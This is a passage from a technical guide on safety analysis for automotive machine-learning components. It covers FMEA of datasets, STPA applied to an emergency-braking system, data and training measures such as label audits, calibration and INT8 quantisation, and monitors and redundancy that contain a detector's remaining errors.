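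The analysis is least specific inside the network. "Use more layers" is a standard response to many weaknesses, but the analysis does not show whether adding layers would fix a particular error. Qi and colleagues allow the team to skip this level if measures at the other levels deal with all the hazards.

Connecting the levels is also difficult. Qi and colleagues suggest looking for matching guide words, so that "no localisation" in the development analysis prompts experts to ask whether it is linked to "no action" in the system analysis. They acknowledge that the choice of words is subjective and that the approach works only if experts use identical words. Two experts who write "no label" and "incomplete label" for the same problem could miss the connection.

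### The dataset as the object of analysis

In the dataset safety analysis under clause 11 of ISO/PAS 8800, engineers can analyse a collection of images as they would a brake valve. They take a property the dataset should have, ask how the data could lack it, and trace the consequences to a safety requirement on the AI system. They then look for the cause in how the team collected, selected or labelled the data, and add a check. For the pedestrian dataset, the guide words could lead to these deviations.

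| Guide word | Deviation in the data | Consequence | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Partly hidden pedestrians have no labels | The model learns to ignore them | Second, independent labelling |
| Less | Few partly hidden pedestrians appear at night | The model misses many of them in the dark | Count them separately for day and night |
| Part of | Boxes enclose only the visible half of a person | The car misjudges the person's size and distance | Compare the boxes with laser measurements |
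| As well as | The test set contains images from the training drives as well as new ones | The test result is too good | Assign each drive to one set only |
| Early | The images are older than the spread of electric scooters | The model mistakes riders for pedestrians and expects them to move slowly | Compare the recording dates with changes in traffic |

Each deviation needs its own data requirement. The team can enter serious deviations in an FMEA to assign actions and record whether they are complete.

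### How far to trust the rows and ratings

Each row of an FMEA normally covers one failure and assumes that everything else works. Suppose the detector sometimes reports a pedestrian half a second late, and the braking software sometimes waits half a second for confirmation. The team might accept each delay in its own row, but together they add almost 14 metres to the stopping distance at 50 km/h. A fault tree can represent the combination with an AND gate once somebody has noticed it. Harm can also arise when every component meets its requirements, in which case there may be no failure to enter. VDA warns that an FMEA does not guarantee completeness and leaves out risks from states that nobody has specified or modelled.

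The occurrence ratings are often guesses, because a team that has trained a dozen models has little evidence of how often its training goes wrong. If one expert rates a cause 3 and another rates it 6, the second rating doubles the risk priority number, although neither expert has measured anything. Where the team can count errors, as in the audit of the labels, it should replace the guess with the count and state how uncertain it is. For the detector, the team can take the miss rate from tests if the test images match the situation described in the row.

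The team can use experience on the road to correct the ratings further. VDA describes an extension of the method, FMEA for monitoring and system response, in which the team rates how often a malfunction occurs in customer use and how well the vehicle recognises and handles it. Reports from cars in use could show, for example, that the detector misses partly hidden pedestrians more often than it did in the tests.

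The risk priority number is not a probability, even when its ratings are well founded. The ratings rank failures but do not measure the distance between them, so a detection rating of 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. In the labelling example, the share of missing labels fell from 15 percent to 1 percent, while the occurrence rating only halved. Very different failures can also have the same risk priority number. The labelling error ends up at 10 × 4 × 3 = 120, the same as a fault that makes the car brake uncomfortably, with severity 5, occurrence 4 and detection 6.

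For this reason, the joint FMEA handbook of the American and German car industries replaced the risk priority number with action priorities in 2019. The team looks up each combination of ratings in a table that gives the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. The labelling error gets a high priority and the uncomfortable braking a low one. For a high priority, the team has to find a further action or record why the existing controls are adequate. The labelling row is therefore not finished, even though its risk priority number fell by four fifths.

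Action priorities still depend on the team's ratings. If the team changed the occurrence rating of the labelling error from 4 to 2, its priority would drop from high to low, skipping medium. On the team's scale, a 2 means fewer than 0.5 percent of the labels are missing. An audit of 600 pedestrians could support that figure with 95 percent confidence only if all of them were labelled. The auditor found six unlabelled, so the rating has to stay at 4.

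## What can go wrong when every component meets its requirement?

Components that work as specified can still cause an accident together. The Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, had to slow its descent with engines and switch them off as soon as it touched the ground. Sensors on its legs were meant to detect touchdown, but they also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected these signals, but the software requirements did not mention them. The software engineers started the landing program early to spread the load on the processor. The program treated the false signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) uses this loss and several aircraft accidents to argue that analysts need to look beyond failed components.

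A failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) of the lander's parts would cover a broken sensor or an engine that does not stop. Leveson's system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats safety as a control problem and identifies dangerous commands whether or not a part has failed.

### The four steps

1. Losses and hazards: analysts list the losses they want to prevent, such as injuries, and the states of the whole system that could lead to them. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards. None should name a component, because a hazard called "brake failure" would draw attention away from other causes.
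2. Control structure: they draw a diagram of the controllers, which can be people or software, with the commands each one gives and the feedback it receives.
3. Unsafe control actions: for each command, they look for circumstances in which giving it, not giving it, giving it at the wrong time or keeping it up for the wrong length of time would lead to a hazard.
4. Loss scenarios: they work out why a controller might act unsafely, or why a safe command might have no effect, as when a car brakes on ice.

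Analysts turn a hazard or an unsafe action into a constraint by inverting it. For example, "aircraft come too close to each other" becomes "aircraft must keep the minimum distance". Analysts also record the links from each scenario back to the unsafe action, hazard and loss.

### Emergency braking as an example

The following example is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. A car's automatic emergency braking system has three main elements: a learned detector that reports pedestrians and vehicles in the camera image, a braking controller written as ordinary code, and a driver. The loss to prevent is injury. One hazard is that the car is on course to hit someone, and another is that it slows so sharply that the car behind cannot stop in time.

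In the control structure, the driver can brake, steer and accelerate, and can cancel automatic braking by pressing the accelerator. The braking controller can apply and release the brakes. The detector supplies the feedback that the braking controller depends on, but gives no commands. The table shows one unsafe action of each type for the braking controller.

| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
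| Not provided | It does not brake when a pedestrian is in the car's path and the driver is not braking |
| Provided wrongly | It brakes hard when the road ahead is clear and another car is close behind |
| Wrong timing or order | It starts braking too late to stop before a pedestrian who has stepped into the road |
| Wrong duration | It releases the brakes while the car is still moving towards the pedestrian |

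Each entry includes the circumstances, because braking hard is dangerous in some situations and necessary in others. The entries describe what is really on the road, even if the software has recorded something else. The fourth step covers the reasons for any difference between the two.

Leveson and Thomas advise against deleting the first entry just because the driver can still brake. STPA covers the worst case, in which the driver is looking at the radio, so an unsafe action stays in the analysis even when a safeguard exists. The driver's commands need the same analysis. For example, a driver who has come to rely on the system might not brake in fog.

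### An accurate detector that is too slow

Suppose the detector must find pedestrians in 95 percent of images, and the braking controller must apply the brakes as soon as it receives three consecutive reports of the same pedestrian. The engineers who wrote the braking rule assumed that a new report would arrive every 50 milliseconds. Later, another team replaces the detector with a larger network. The new detector finds pedestrians in 97 percent of the stored test images, but takes 200 milliseconds to process each image on the car's computer.

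Both components meet their requirements. A pedestrian steps out 16 metres ahead of the car, which is travelling at 50 km/h and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. With the old detector, three reports take at least 150 milliseconds. The car travels about 2 metres in that time and needs another 12 to stop, so it stops about 2 metres short of the pedestrian. With the new detector, three reports take at least 600 milliseconds. The car travels more than 8 metres before it starts braking, and hits the pedestrian at about 30 km/h.

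A test on stored images cannot reveal this problem, because the network receives each image only when it is ready. An FMEA row for late results would reveal it only if somebody had specified when a result counts as late. In STPA, the analyst starts from "braking too late" and works through possible causes, including a broken controller, a flawed rule and wrong, missing or delayed feedback. For delayed feedback, the analyst asks how old a report may be when the controller uses it.

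The obvious fix can create another scenario. A programmer could make the controller read the latest report every 50 milliseconds and brake after three readings. This would save time, but all three could be of the same report, so one false detection could make the car brake on a clear road.

For each unsafe action, the analyst then writes a scenario, a constraint that would prevent it, and a check on the complete vehicle.

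| Loss scenario | Constraint | Check in the integrated system |
|---|---|---|
| No braking: the pedestrian passes behind a lamp post, and the controller starts counting reports from zero | The controller shall keep a record of a pedestrian for at least half a second after the last report | Move a dummy behind a post on a test track and record whether the car brakes |
| Braking on a clear road: the controller counts one false report three times | The controller shall count each report once, using its time stamp | Insert one false report while the car is driving and confirm that it does not brake |
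| Late braking: the detector reports too slowly | Braking shall begin within 200 milliseconds of the pedestrian coming into view | Pull a dummy into the road while the computer is under its heaviest load, and time the rise in brake pressure |
| Braking ends too soon: the startled driver presses the accelerator, and the controller cancels braking | The controller shall cancel only if the driver holds the accelerator down for a full second | Test with surprised drivers, and with drivers who want to cancel a false alarm |

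The time limit applies to the whole path from the camera to the brakes. Engineers can divide it into limits for the detector, the controller and the connection between them. They still have to measure the total time in the car, because a busy street may slow the detector down and other software may compete for the same computer. They also have to repeat the measurement whenever they replace the neural network.

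The accelerator constraint prevents one hazard but makes another worse, because a driver who wants to cancel a false alarm now has to wait. The analyst has to go back to the third step and consider braking that lasts too long. The team may find that a second is too long and have to choose a compromise.

Engineers can write the checks as automated tests. *Combining STPA and BDD for Safety Analysis and Verification in Agile Development* (Wang and Wagner, 2018) combines STPA with behaviour-driven development, in which a test describes a starting situation, an event and the expected result. For the slow detector, a test could state that if a car is travelling at 50 km/h and a pedestrian appears 16 metres ahead, the car begins braking within 200 milliseconds. Running this test in simulation after every software change would catch many problems early, but only if the simulation reproduces the detector's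 real processing time.

### Including the people who train the model

The slow detector became dangerous when a development team chose a larger network. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components and found that most modelled only the finished system in operation. Its table lists only two that also covered development and only four that derived test cases, so most stopped at requirements or proposals for a new design.

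Qi and colleagues propose an extension of STPA called DeepSTPA. It models the layers inside the network and adds control loops for data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment, with the developers as controllers. They apply it to an emergency braking system trained by reinforcement learning. The unsafe actions they identify include choosing the wrong training settings and designing an incomplete reward function, for example by forgetting a secondary goal. An analysis of the car in operation would show only that the system gave the wrong braking signal.

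For the slow detector, an analyst could treat releasing a new network as a control action and the test results as feedback. The results include accuracy but not processing time, so the team cannot tell that the release is unsafe. The constraint would be that the team must measure a network's processing time on the car's computer before releasing it. A reviewer can check the release records for that measurement.

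The analysis inside the network is less convincing. One of the unsafe control actions that Qi and colleagues list is a layer scanning its input in steps too large to pick up enough detail. Under the definitions in the *STPA Handbook*, this is a cause of an unsafe control action rather than the action itself, because the layer does not command anything. The resulting requirements are general advice, such as adding varied training data or replaying past experiences during training. The training process that Qi and colleagues analysed already included a store of past experiences for replay. None of the requirements has a threshold for deciding whether the system passes.

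Qi and colleagues conclude that DeepSTPA is more effective than ordinary STPA, but this is their own qualitative judgement. They rate DeepSTPA's coverage of hazards as comprehensive and STPA's as partial, but did not count the hazards each method found. They also rate DeepSTPA as slower and more difficult.

ISO includes an STPA example in an annex to ISO/PAS 8800. The annex is informative, so developers can use it as a model but do not have to follow it to claim conformity.

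### Does STPA find more than FMEA or fault trees?

Leveson and Thomas, who advocate STPA, write that in every comparison it found everything the older methods found, plus many more scenarios, and took much less time and money. Two other studies had more mixed results.

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) had 21 students use three safety analysis methods on software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. The students were split into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system, after two hours of training per method.

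| Method | Average share of all reported requirements | Average share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44.3% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| FTA | 23.1% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA led on both measures of requirements but took the longest. Dividing the share of requirements by the time reduces its lead over FMEA from 36 percent to about 10 percent. The shares in the first column add up to 100 percent because they compare each method with the combined output of all three. They do not show how many requirements no group found, or how important STPA's extra requirements were.

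The experiment also produced only nine lists of requirements, three per method, because the students pooled their findings within each group. One unusually thorough group could therefore have affected the result. The students had little experience of safety analysis, and none of the systems was described as containing a trained model. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had also developed software for STPA, so they had some stake in the outcome.

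The closest comparison to the braking example is *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, a 2017 case study by Sulaman, Beer and colleagues. They applied FMEA to a collision avoidance system with radar, a camera and automatic braking, and concluded that it gave similar results to their earlier STPA of the same system.

One possible explanation is that their FMEA covered software defects, errors at the interfaces between components and violations of time limits as well as broken parts, so it could have included a detector that reports too slowly. Because the STPA came first, its findings may also have influenced the FMEA. The study suggests that a broad FMEA can find many of the problems for which engineers recommend STPA, but given these possibilities, it doesn't show that the methods are equivalent.

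Recent work gives reasons to use STPA for automated systems but does not establish whether it finds hazards that other methods miss. Shefa and Topcu (2025), in *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods*, consider FMEA poorly suited to finding system failures that arise from unforeseen interactions. They did not assess STPA, and they recommend a different method that simulates how faults spread. In *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers*, which discusses automated ships monitored from the shore, Neurohr, Saager and colleagues (2025) cite a review in which STPA was the only method applied with explicit attention to communication between ship and shore. The review shows which method researchers chose, but another method might have found the same hazards. Kou and colleagues' analysis of a highway driving function shows that STPA can produce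 requirements for a learned system, but not that FMEA would have missed them.

For a system like the braking example, using STPA as well as FMEA is reasonable, because STPA makes analysts examine timing and feedback even when no component has failed. The evidence does not support using STPA instead of the other methods.

### Limits of the method

STPA does not produce probabilities. "The car must brake for a pedestrian in its path" is a sensible constraint, but no learned detector will detect every pedestrian, so the team still needs a fault tree or a similar calculation to decide how many misses it can permit.

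The results also depend on the diagram and on the people who use it. A control structure shows commands and information but usually leaves out physical relationships, such as the distance between two parts, so an analyst could overlook a common cause such as spray on two neighbouring sensors. An analyst can still fail to think of the circumstances in which braking is dangerous, even if the four types of unsafe action are provably complete, as Leveson and Thomas state. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal procedure for the last step, partly because new analysts may get stuck and reviewers need a way to find gaps.

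A thorough analysis can also produce more scenarios than a team can handle. If three controllers have five commands each, and each command can be unsafe in four ways, there are 60 combinations to examine. With five scenarios for each combination, the team would have to turn 300 scenarios into constraints and tests. Analysts can rank scenarios by the losses they lead to, but in the braking example every scenario leads to injury. A guide from the Finnish research centre VTT treats setting priorities as an extension to STPA. To rank scenarios with equally serious consequences, the team has to estimate how likely each one is, as it would in an FMEA.

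## Which data and training measures reduce wrong outputs?

Safety analysis gives the team a list of errors to reduce, such as pedestrians missed in heavy rain, and the likely causes of each. A measure helps only if it removes the actual cause. The table lists the usual measures for each of six causes, and separates records that a team applied a measure from measurements of its effect.

| Cause | Measure | Requirement it serves | Record that the team did it | Measurement of the effect |
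|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing conditions | Targeted collection, synthetic images | The data cover every relevant condition | Image counts per condition, with the source of each image | Miss rate in that condition, on real images |
| Wrong labels | Label audit and correction | Labels are accurate and complete | Audit log, old and new dataset versions | Label errors in a fresh sample, miss rate after retraining |
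| Leakage | Separation by drive or place | Test data are independent of training data | List of drives in each set, search for near-duplicates | Change in the score once shared drives are gone |
| Sensitivity to small changes | Augmentation, robust training | Performance holds over a stated range of disturbances | Training settings and transformations | Miss rate on disturbed images |
| Overconfident scores | Calibration | Confidence thresholds have their intended meaning | Calibration data and fitted values | Calibration error in each condition |
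| Compression and target chip | Training with simulated rounding, tests on the chip | The limits hold for the model in the car | Converter version and settings, identity of the installed file | Same test images before and after conversion |

### Conditions missing from the data

In the fault tree example, the camera missed 8.2 percent of pedestrians in heavy rain and was allowed to miss about 3.5 percent. The team can estimate how many rainy images it needs before sending cars out to collect them. The National Academies recommend a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the amount of training data. Suppose going from 1,000 to 2,000 rainy images cuts the miss rate by a quarter, to 6.2 percent. If every further doubling did the same, the team would need about 8,000 images in total. If the curve flattened at 5 percent, more images would not be enough, and the team would have to examine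 the labels or the camera.

A model can perform poorly in rare conditions even when its training data covers them well, because training normally minimises the average error. Cost-sensitive learning counters this by giving some errors more weight. For example, missing a pedestrian in the rain might count ten times as much as missing one on a dry day.

Some conditions are too rare, expensive or dangerous to record, so teams generate images of them. Chigot, Wilson and colleagues tried this for aircraft landing systems in *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (2025). They first trained a detector on 1,000 real daytime images from 19 airports. They then added 10,000 flight simulator images, half of them at night, and tested on 200 real night images from eight other airports. Average precision, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 15.2 to 43.8 with the best way of mixing real and simulated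 images. Training on simulated images alone gave 43.2.

The gain is large, but the experiment does not show how much of it came from the darkness in the images. The simulated set also covered 199 airports instead of 19, and Chigot and colleagues report no night result for a detector trained only on simulated daytime images. The night score remained far below the same detector's daytime score of 67.5, so an aircraft manufacturer could not treat night landings as solved.

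Synthetic images need their own validation, since a detector may learn features that exist only in the simulator. A team can check for this by generating images of a condition for which some real images exist and comparing the detector's results on both sets. *Making the Discrete Continuous* (Pais, Faccio and Clausen, 2026) did this for pedestrians in the dark by altering raw camera data to match the sensor's noise in low light. A detector performed similarly on the real and synthetic images, which supports using the synthetic ones. However, a detector could score 80 percent on both sets and miss different kinds of pedestrian in each, so a team should compare individual errors as well.

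A team that adds training data for a particular condition also has to test in that condition. *RailSyn* (2026) generates images of obstacles on railway tracks to fill gaps where a detector is uncertain, and improved nine detectors by up to 4.9 points. In a separate experiment, training with 200 bad-weather images gave a score of 73.1 percent, compared with 72.6 percent for simple weather filters. But the test images had no bad weather, so the result does not show whether the detector finds more obstacles in bad weather.

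Another option is to insert rare objects into real images. *LTDA-Drive* (2025) replaced cars with pedestrians and cyclists in KITTI, a public set of street images recorded from a car, and raised the share of cyclists from 4.24 to 7.56 percent of all objects. That figure belongs in the table's fourth column, since only the miss rate for cyclists would show whether wrong outputs decreased. *Scene-Aware Location Modeling for Data Augmentation in Automotive Object Detection* (2025) compared several ways of inserting objects into another driving dataset. All of them improved average performance, but performance on small objects hardly changed. Distant pedestrians appear small in images, so these methods might do little to help a car brake early for them.

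Synthetic data is most useful when real data is scarce. *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) used a network that redraws images in the style of another condition, and found that the benefit shrank, and could even become slightly negative, as real images of that condition became available.

### Wrong and inconsistent labels

A label audit compares the existing labels with a more careful second set. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) audited the pedestrian labels in the KITTI dataset. People marked every visible person, then at least eleven annotators answered short questions about each box, such as whether it contained a real human. Their combined answers gave a probability instead of a yes or no, so doubtful cases stayed visible. The audit found that at least 18 percent of pedestrian labels were missing or badly placed.

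Software can reduce the work in an audit by flagging places where a detector disagrees with the labels, so that people review only those. However, even the best methods in this study missed up to 66 percent of the errors, and careless correction could add more errors than it removed.

In a larger audit, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues relabelled four public datasets (*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, 2026). The number of labelled objects in KITTI rose by 60 percent, from 39,597 to 63,348. Much of this increase depends on what counts as an error, because the new labels cover distant or crowded areas that the original annotators had deliberately marked "don't care". Among objects at least 40 pixels high on which annotators strongly agreed, missing labels amounted to only 2.4 percent of the original total.

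The new labels changed the test results far more than most training measures do. The average precision of YOLOv8-L, a widely used detector, fell from 74.7 on the old KITTI labels to 26.7 on the new ones. That of Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector that finds objects from text descriptions, rose from 29.2 to 39.4. A team choosing between these two detectors on KITTI would have reversed its decision, although Penquitt and colleagues describe the rankings as largely stable across the datasets.

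Part of YOLOv8-L's drop comes from a change in the task, since detectors had learned from the original labels to ignore the "don't care" areas. The experiment used detectors trained on the old labels, so it shows how labels affect measured performance, but not how much retraining on better labels would help. The first step for a safety team is to make the labelling rule match the requirement. If the car has to find pedestrians at 80 metres, the annotators cannot skip people who look small at that distance.

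The same audit tested error-finding software on real mistakes. Reviewing the places where the detector disagreed with the labels, starting with its most confident disagreements, worked better than three specialised methods. On KITTI, this simple approach found 62 percent of the errors, and 57 percent of the places it flagged were real errors. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) reports better results on real errors from a method trained on simulated ones, but the 2026 comparison did not include that method. Until a method finds nearly all errors, the team also needs people to check a random sample of images in full, because the flagged places alone cannot show how many errors remain.

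### Leakage between training and test data

The team cannot tell whether any other measure worked unless it keeps training and test data separate, although the separation doesn't itself improve the detector. Leakage happens when information from the test data reaches training. For example, successive camera frames are almost identical, so assigning frames to the two sets at random would put near-copies of the training images into the test set.

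For example, suppose a detector finds 99 percent of pedestrians on drives it was trained on and 85 percent on new ones. If 40 percent of the test images come from the training drives, the measured rate is 0.4 × 99 + 0.6 × 85, or 90.6 percent. The detector would pass a 90 percent requirement that it does not meet on new drives.

The remedy is to put all the data from any one drive or place in the same set. Chigot and colleagues noticed that their images of any one airport looked much alike, so they kept the eight test airports out of both the real and the simulated training data. A team that makes synthetic images by altering real ones has to keep each altered image in the same set as its original.

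Test data can also leak when a team uses it to choose between models. If a team tests 50 versions of a model on the same images and keeps the best, part of that version's lead is luck. Machine-learning teams therefore make such choices on a separate "validation set", a term unrelated to safety validation, and save the test set for the end. The National Academies go further and want a separate team to specify and collect the verification data.

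### Sensitivity to small changes in the input

A detector may recognise a traffic light in one image and miss it after a slight change in the light or the camera. *TigAug* (2025) applied twelve transformations to traffic-light images, which altered the weather, the camera effects or the traffic lights themselves. The detectors' mean average precision fell by 39.8 percent on average, and by 63.9 percent for the most damaging transformation.

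Augmentation applies similar changes to the training images, so that the detector learns to give the right answer despite them. The software also has to adjust the labels. If it moves a traffic light, it has to move its bounding box too, and if it turns a red light green, it has to change the class.

Robust training instead searches for the most harmful change within a permitted range and trains against it. For an image x with label y, a change δ no larger than ε, and a loss L that measures the error, training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average over all training images of

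max L(θ, x + δ, y), for all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Adversarial training can reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, as it did in Dong and colleagues' photograph experiment. According to the National Academies, researchers had not raised robust accuracy much above 70 percent on an established benchmark by 2025.

Both methods protect mainly against the kinds of change used in training. A detector trained with artificial fog may learn to recognise patterns that the fog software produces, so the team should also test it with real fog and with disturbances absent from its training.

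### Overconfident scores

The rest of the car may rely on a detector's confidence scores. In the hands-off driving example, the car had to enter a safe state when confidence fell below 0.80. This threshold only makes sense if the scores are calibrated, meaning that detections with a score of 0.80 are correct about 80 percent of the time.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Testers sort the detections into groups with similar scores, then compare each group's average confidence with the share that is correct. If group b contains nᵦ of the N detections,

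calibration error = Σ (nᵦ ÷ N) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

Suppose a detector reports 1,000 objects. It gives 600 of them a score of 0.95, and 486 of these (81 percent) are correct. It gives the other 400 a score of 0.70, and 240 of these (60 percent) are correct. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.14 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.124.

Temperature scaling is a simple correction in which engineers divide the network's raw output z by a constant T before the network turns it into a score. They fit T on separate data. With T = 2, the scores in the example become 0.81 and 0.60, and the calibration error falls to about 0.004. The National Academies write that calibration needs comparatively little data, but that the data should resemble what the system encounters in use as closely as possible.

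Good calibration on average can hide bad calibration at night. Suppose 120 of the 600 high-scoring detections were at night and only 60 of those were correct. After temperature scaling, the night detections still have a score of 0.81, although half of them are wrong. Testers therefore have to calculate the calibration error separately for each important condition.

Calibration also cannot recover a missed pedestrian, because the detector gives no score to an object it doesn't report. Calibration changes the scores, so the team has to review every threshold that uses them. In the example, a rule to brake at a score of 0.90 would have been triggered by 600 detections before calibration and by none afterwards.

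### Compression and the target chip

Engineers usually train a network with 32-bit numbers, but the car's computer may run it with 8-bit integers (INT8) to save memory and power. This conversion, called quantisation, divides each number by a scale factor and rounds the result to an integer between −127 and 127.

Le, Szczepanski and Poreba (2026), in *Enabling Fully Integer-Only Inference for Lightweight Detection Transformers*, describe how a shared scale can destroy information. If one group of values inside the network reaches 100 and another only reaches 1, a scale that suits the first group is 100 ÷ 127, or about 0.79, and every value in the second group is rounded to −0.79, 0 or 0.79. Le and colleagues give each group its own scale. This and other changes made their detector about 3.6 times smaller, with what they call a moderate loss of accuracy.

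The simplest way to quantise a network is to convert it to lower-precision numbers after training. *Real-Time Multi-Object Tracking using YOLOv8 and SORT on a SoC FPGA* (2025) explains that in quantisation-aware training, the software rounds the numbers when it calculates each output during training, but keeps and adjusts the full-precision weights. The network thus learns weights that still work after rounding. This method usually preserves more accuracy than converting the network after training, but training takes longer.

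Even a correctly converted model can give different outputs on another chip. Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, ran an image classifier on several processors with the same model file and the same scales. With 32-bit numbers, every pair of processors compared gave the same answers for all 1,000 images. With INT8, processors that used different routines for the integer arithmetic gave different answers for 35 to 42 images, while two that used the same routine gave the same answers for all of them. Average accuracy stayed the same because the gains and losses balanced out, so an ordinary accuracy report would not show that answers had changed.

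INT8 was not always faster either. On a desktop processor without suitable instructions, it raised the time per image from 9.3 to 16.3 milliseconds. A slower detector can make a car brake too late, as the emergency braking example showed. Shin tested one unit of each device, so his figures may not apply to other units or to a pedestrian detector, but they are a good reason to repeat the safety tests, including those of calibration, on the computer that goes into the car. *Edge AI for Automotive Vulnerable Road User Safety* (2026) notes that nobody had studied whether a small network keeps the calibration it acquires from a larger one after conversion to INT8.

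### Confidence in the development tools

All these measures depend on software that can contain faults. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* notes that under ISO/PAS 8800 the focus of safety work shifts from the implementation to the data and tools. ISO/PAS 8800 has a separate clause on confidence in training frameworks and other tools. For conventional development, ISO 26262 already has engineers assess whether a tool could introduce an error or fail to detect one, and how likely they would be to notice such a failure.

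A fault in a training framework might keep required data from reaching the model. Suppose a dataset contains the required 10,000 night images, and a reviewer has counted them. The program that loads the images cannot read the night camera's format and skips those files without a warning. Every document is correct, but the model was not trained on any night images. Counting the images that reach the training step, instead of those on the disk, would expose the fault.

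Labelling tools can introduce errors that look like human judgement. When Penquitt and colleagues showed annotators a proposed class, the annotators tended to accept it. For kitchen objects, this raised the proposed class's share of the answers by 16.8 percentage points, and a statistical correction reduced the bias to 7.2 points. In the runway experiment, software used GPS positions to draw the boxes on the real images, so a calibration error could have shifted a box, and clouds could have hidden a labelled runway.

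Shin found a fault of this kind in a converter. One manufacturer's software ignored the scales he supplied, and accuracy fell from 75 to 0.5 percent, although the model compiled and ran without an error message. Another manufacturer's software rejected a similar file, which is much safer. Any accuracy test on the chip would reveal such a large drop, but it could miss a converter fault that affects only the outputs for small objects. The team should therefore compare the detections before and after conversion image by image, and repeat the comparison after each tool update.

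### Is carrying out a measure evidence of safety?

A measure contributes to the project's assurance argument when the team can connect it to a measured reduction in a specific error. These records alone show only that the team did the work. A team can collect rainy images, correct its labels and calibrate its scores, and the detector may still miss too many pedestrians.

Calim, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-oriented sidewalk and road segmentation for smartphone-based assistive navigation*, show why the error must be specified. Their models label each pixel of an image for a future phone app that would guide blind pedestrians. The most dangerous error is labelling road as sidewalk. They trained baseline models on their own set of pedestrian-view images, then tried adding images labelled by another model, synthetic images, or both. The table shows results for models that were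 first trained on ApolloScape, a dataset of street scenes.

| Training | Average overlap with the correct labels (mean IoU) | Road labelled as sidewalk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, own images only | 0.683 | 10.2% |
| Machine-labelled images, then synthetic images | 0.694 | 10.5% |
| Synthetic images, then machine-labelled images | 0.691 | 9.2% |

A team that looked only at the average would have picked the wrong training order. The order with the best average did not reduce the dangerous error and may have increased it slightly, though a difference of 0.3 points could be chance. The opposite order had a slightly lower average but made fewer dangerous errors, and it also made fewer with each of the other four source datasets.

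Measuring only the dangerous error can also mislead. A model that never reports a sidewalk would never mistake a road for one, but it would be useless as a guide. In another training setting, the dangerous error fell from 10.2 to 8.7 percent, but the average overlap also fell, from 0.683 to 0.548. Calim and colleagues did not count such cases as safety improvements. The team therefore has to check that other errors have not increased.

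A real reduction may still fall short of the requirement. Suppose the rain measures cut the number of missed pedestrians from 33 (8.2 percent) to 14 (3.5 percent) in the same 400 test cases. This is good evidence that the measures worked. But the true miss rate could plausibly be between 2.1 and 5.8 percent, so the test does not yet show that the camera meets its limit of 3.5 percent.

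## How do monitors and redundancy contain the wrong outputs that remain?

Better data and training reduce a detector's errors, but some remain. Engineers can block a wrong output before it reaches the brakes, add a second detector, or keep the car out of conditions where the first one performs badly. Each design moves part of a safety requirement from the AI component to another part of the system.

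| Design | Requirement that moves | Where it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Simple monitor | No output outside the safe range gets through | Ordinary code around the AI component |
| Plausibility check across sensors | The system rejects outputs that contradict other measurements | The other sensors and the comparison software |
| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | The system does not act on images unlike the training data | A separate input checker |
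| Diverse redundant channels | At least one channel reports each pedestrian | All the channels together, and the rule that combines them |
| Restricted operating conditions | The function is safe in heavy rain | A rain sensor, and the driver who takes over |
| Fallback to a safe state | The car stays safe after a failure | A fallback controller or the driver |

ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers several of these designs, including redundancy, diversity and supervision functions that keep behaviour within safe limits. Moving a requirement from the model to another component helps most if that component is easier to verify. Engineers can test a rain sensor by established methods, but a second neural network is hard to verify for the same reasons as the first.

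### What a simple monitor has to catch

In the basic monitor design, a complex component carries out the system's function and a simpler monitor can block its output. The complex component performs better in normal operation, but if it fails, the monitor takes over with lower performance or only keeps the system safe. Engineers can assign the strictest safety requirements to the monitor because it is simple enough to develop by established methods. If the complex component contains AI, they often call the monitor a safety cage.

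According to Skoglund and colleagues, the monitor in this design must be able to intervene in every failure mode of the complex AI component. If it cannot, the two share responsibility for safety, and the AI component must still meet some of the safety requirements.

Suppose a model produces a dangerous output once every 1,000 hours, and the safety requirement allows only one to get through every million hours. The monitor then has to catch 99.9 percent of them. If 5 percent of the dangerous outputs are of a kind the monitor cannot detect, one gets through every 20,000 hours, however well the monitor handles the others. To meet the requirement, the model would have to make errors of that kind 50 times less often.

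### A monitor for a battery estimator

Skoglund and colleagues, at the Swedish research institute RISE, applied this design to software that estimates how full an electric car's battery is. Traditional software counts the charge that flows in and out, compares the battery's voltage at rest with known values, and uses physical models. Their example instead uses a neural network to estimate the charge from voltage, current and temperature. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can then overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment. In extreme cases the heating sustains itself (thermal runaway).

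The proposed monitor reads the voltage and temperature and withholds the network's estimate when necessary to prevent thermal runaway. The charging system therefore needs a rule for what to do without an estimate, such as to stop charging.

Because the estimator acts as a sensor, Skoglund and colleagues took four typical sensor failure modes from ISO 26262. They assigned conventional checks to the monitor and listed the concerns that remain with the model.

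| Failure mode | Example | Check assigned to the monitor | Work that remains for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of range | The estimate is 130% | Plausibility check using diverse inputs | Show that the system responds properly to invalid sensor values |
| Offset | The estimate is always 10 points too low | Voting, correlation between sensors, plausibility check | Compare outputs with expected ones on test patterns |
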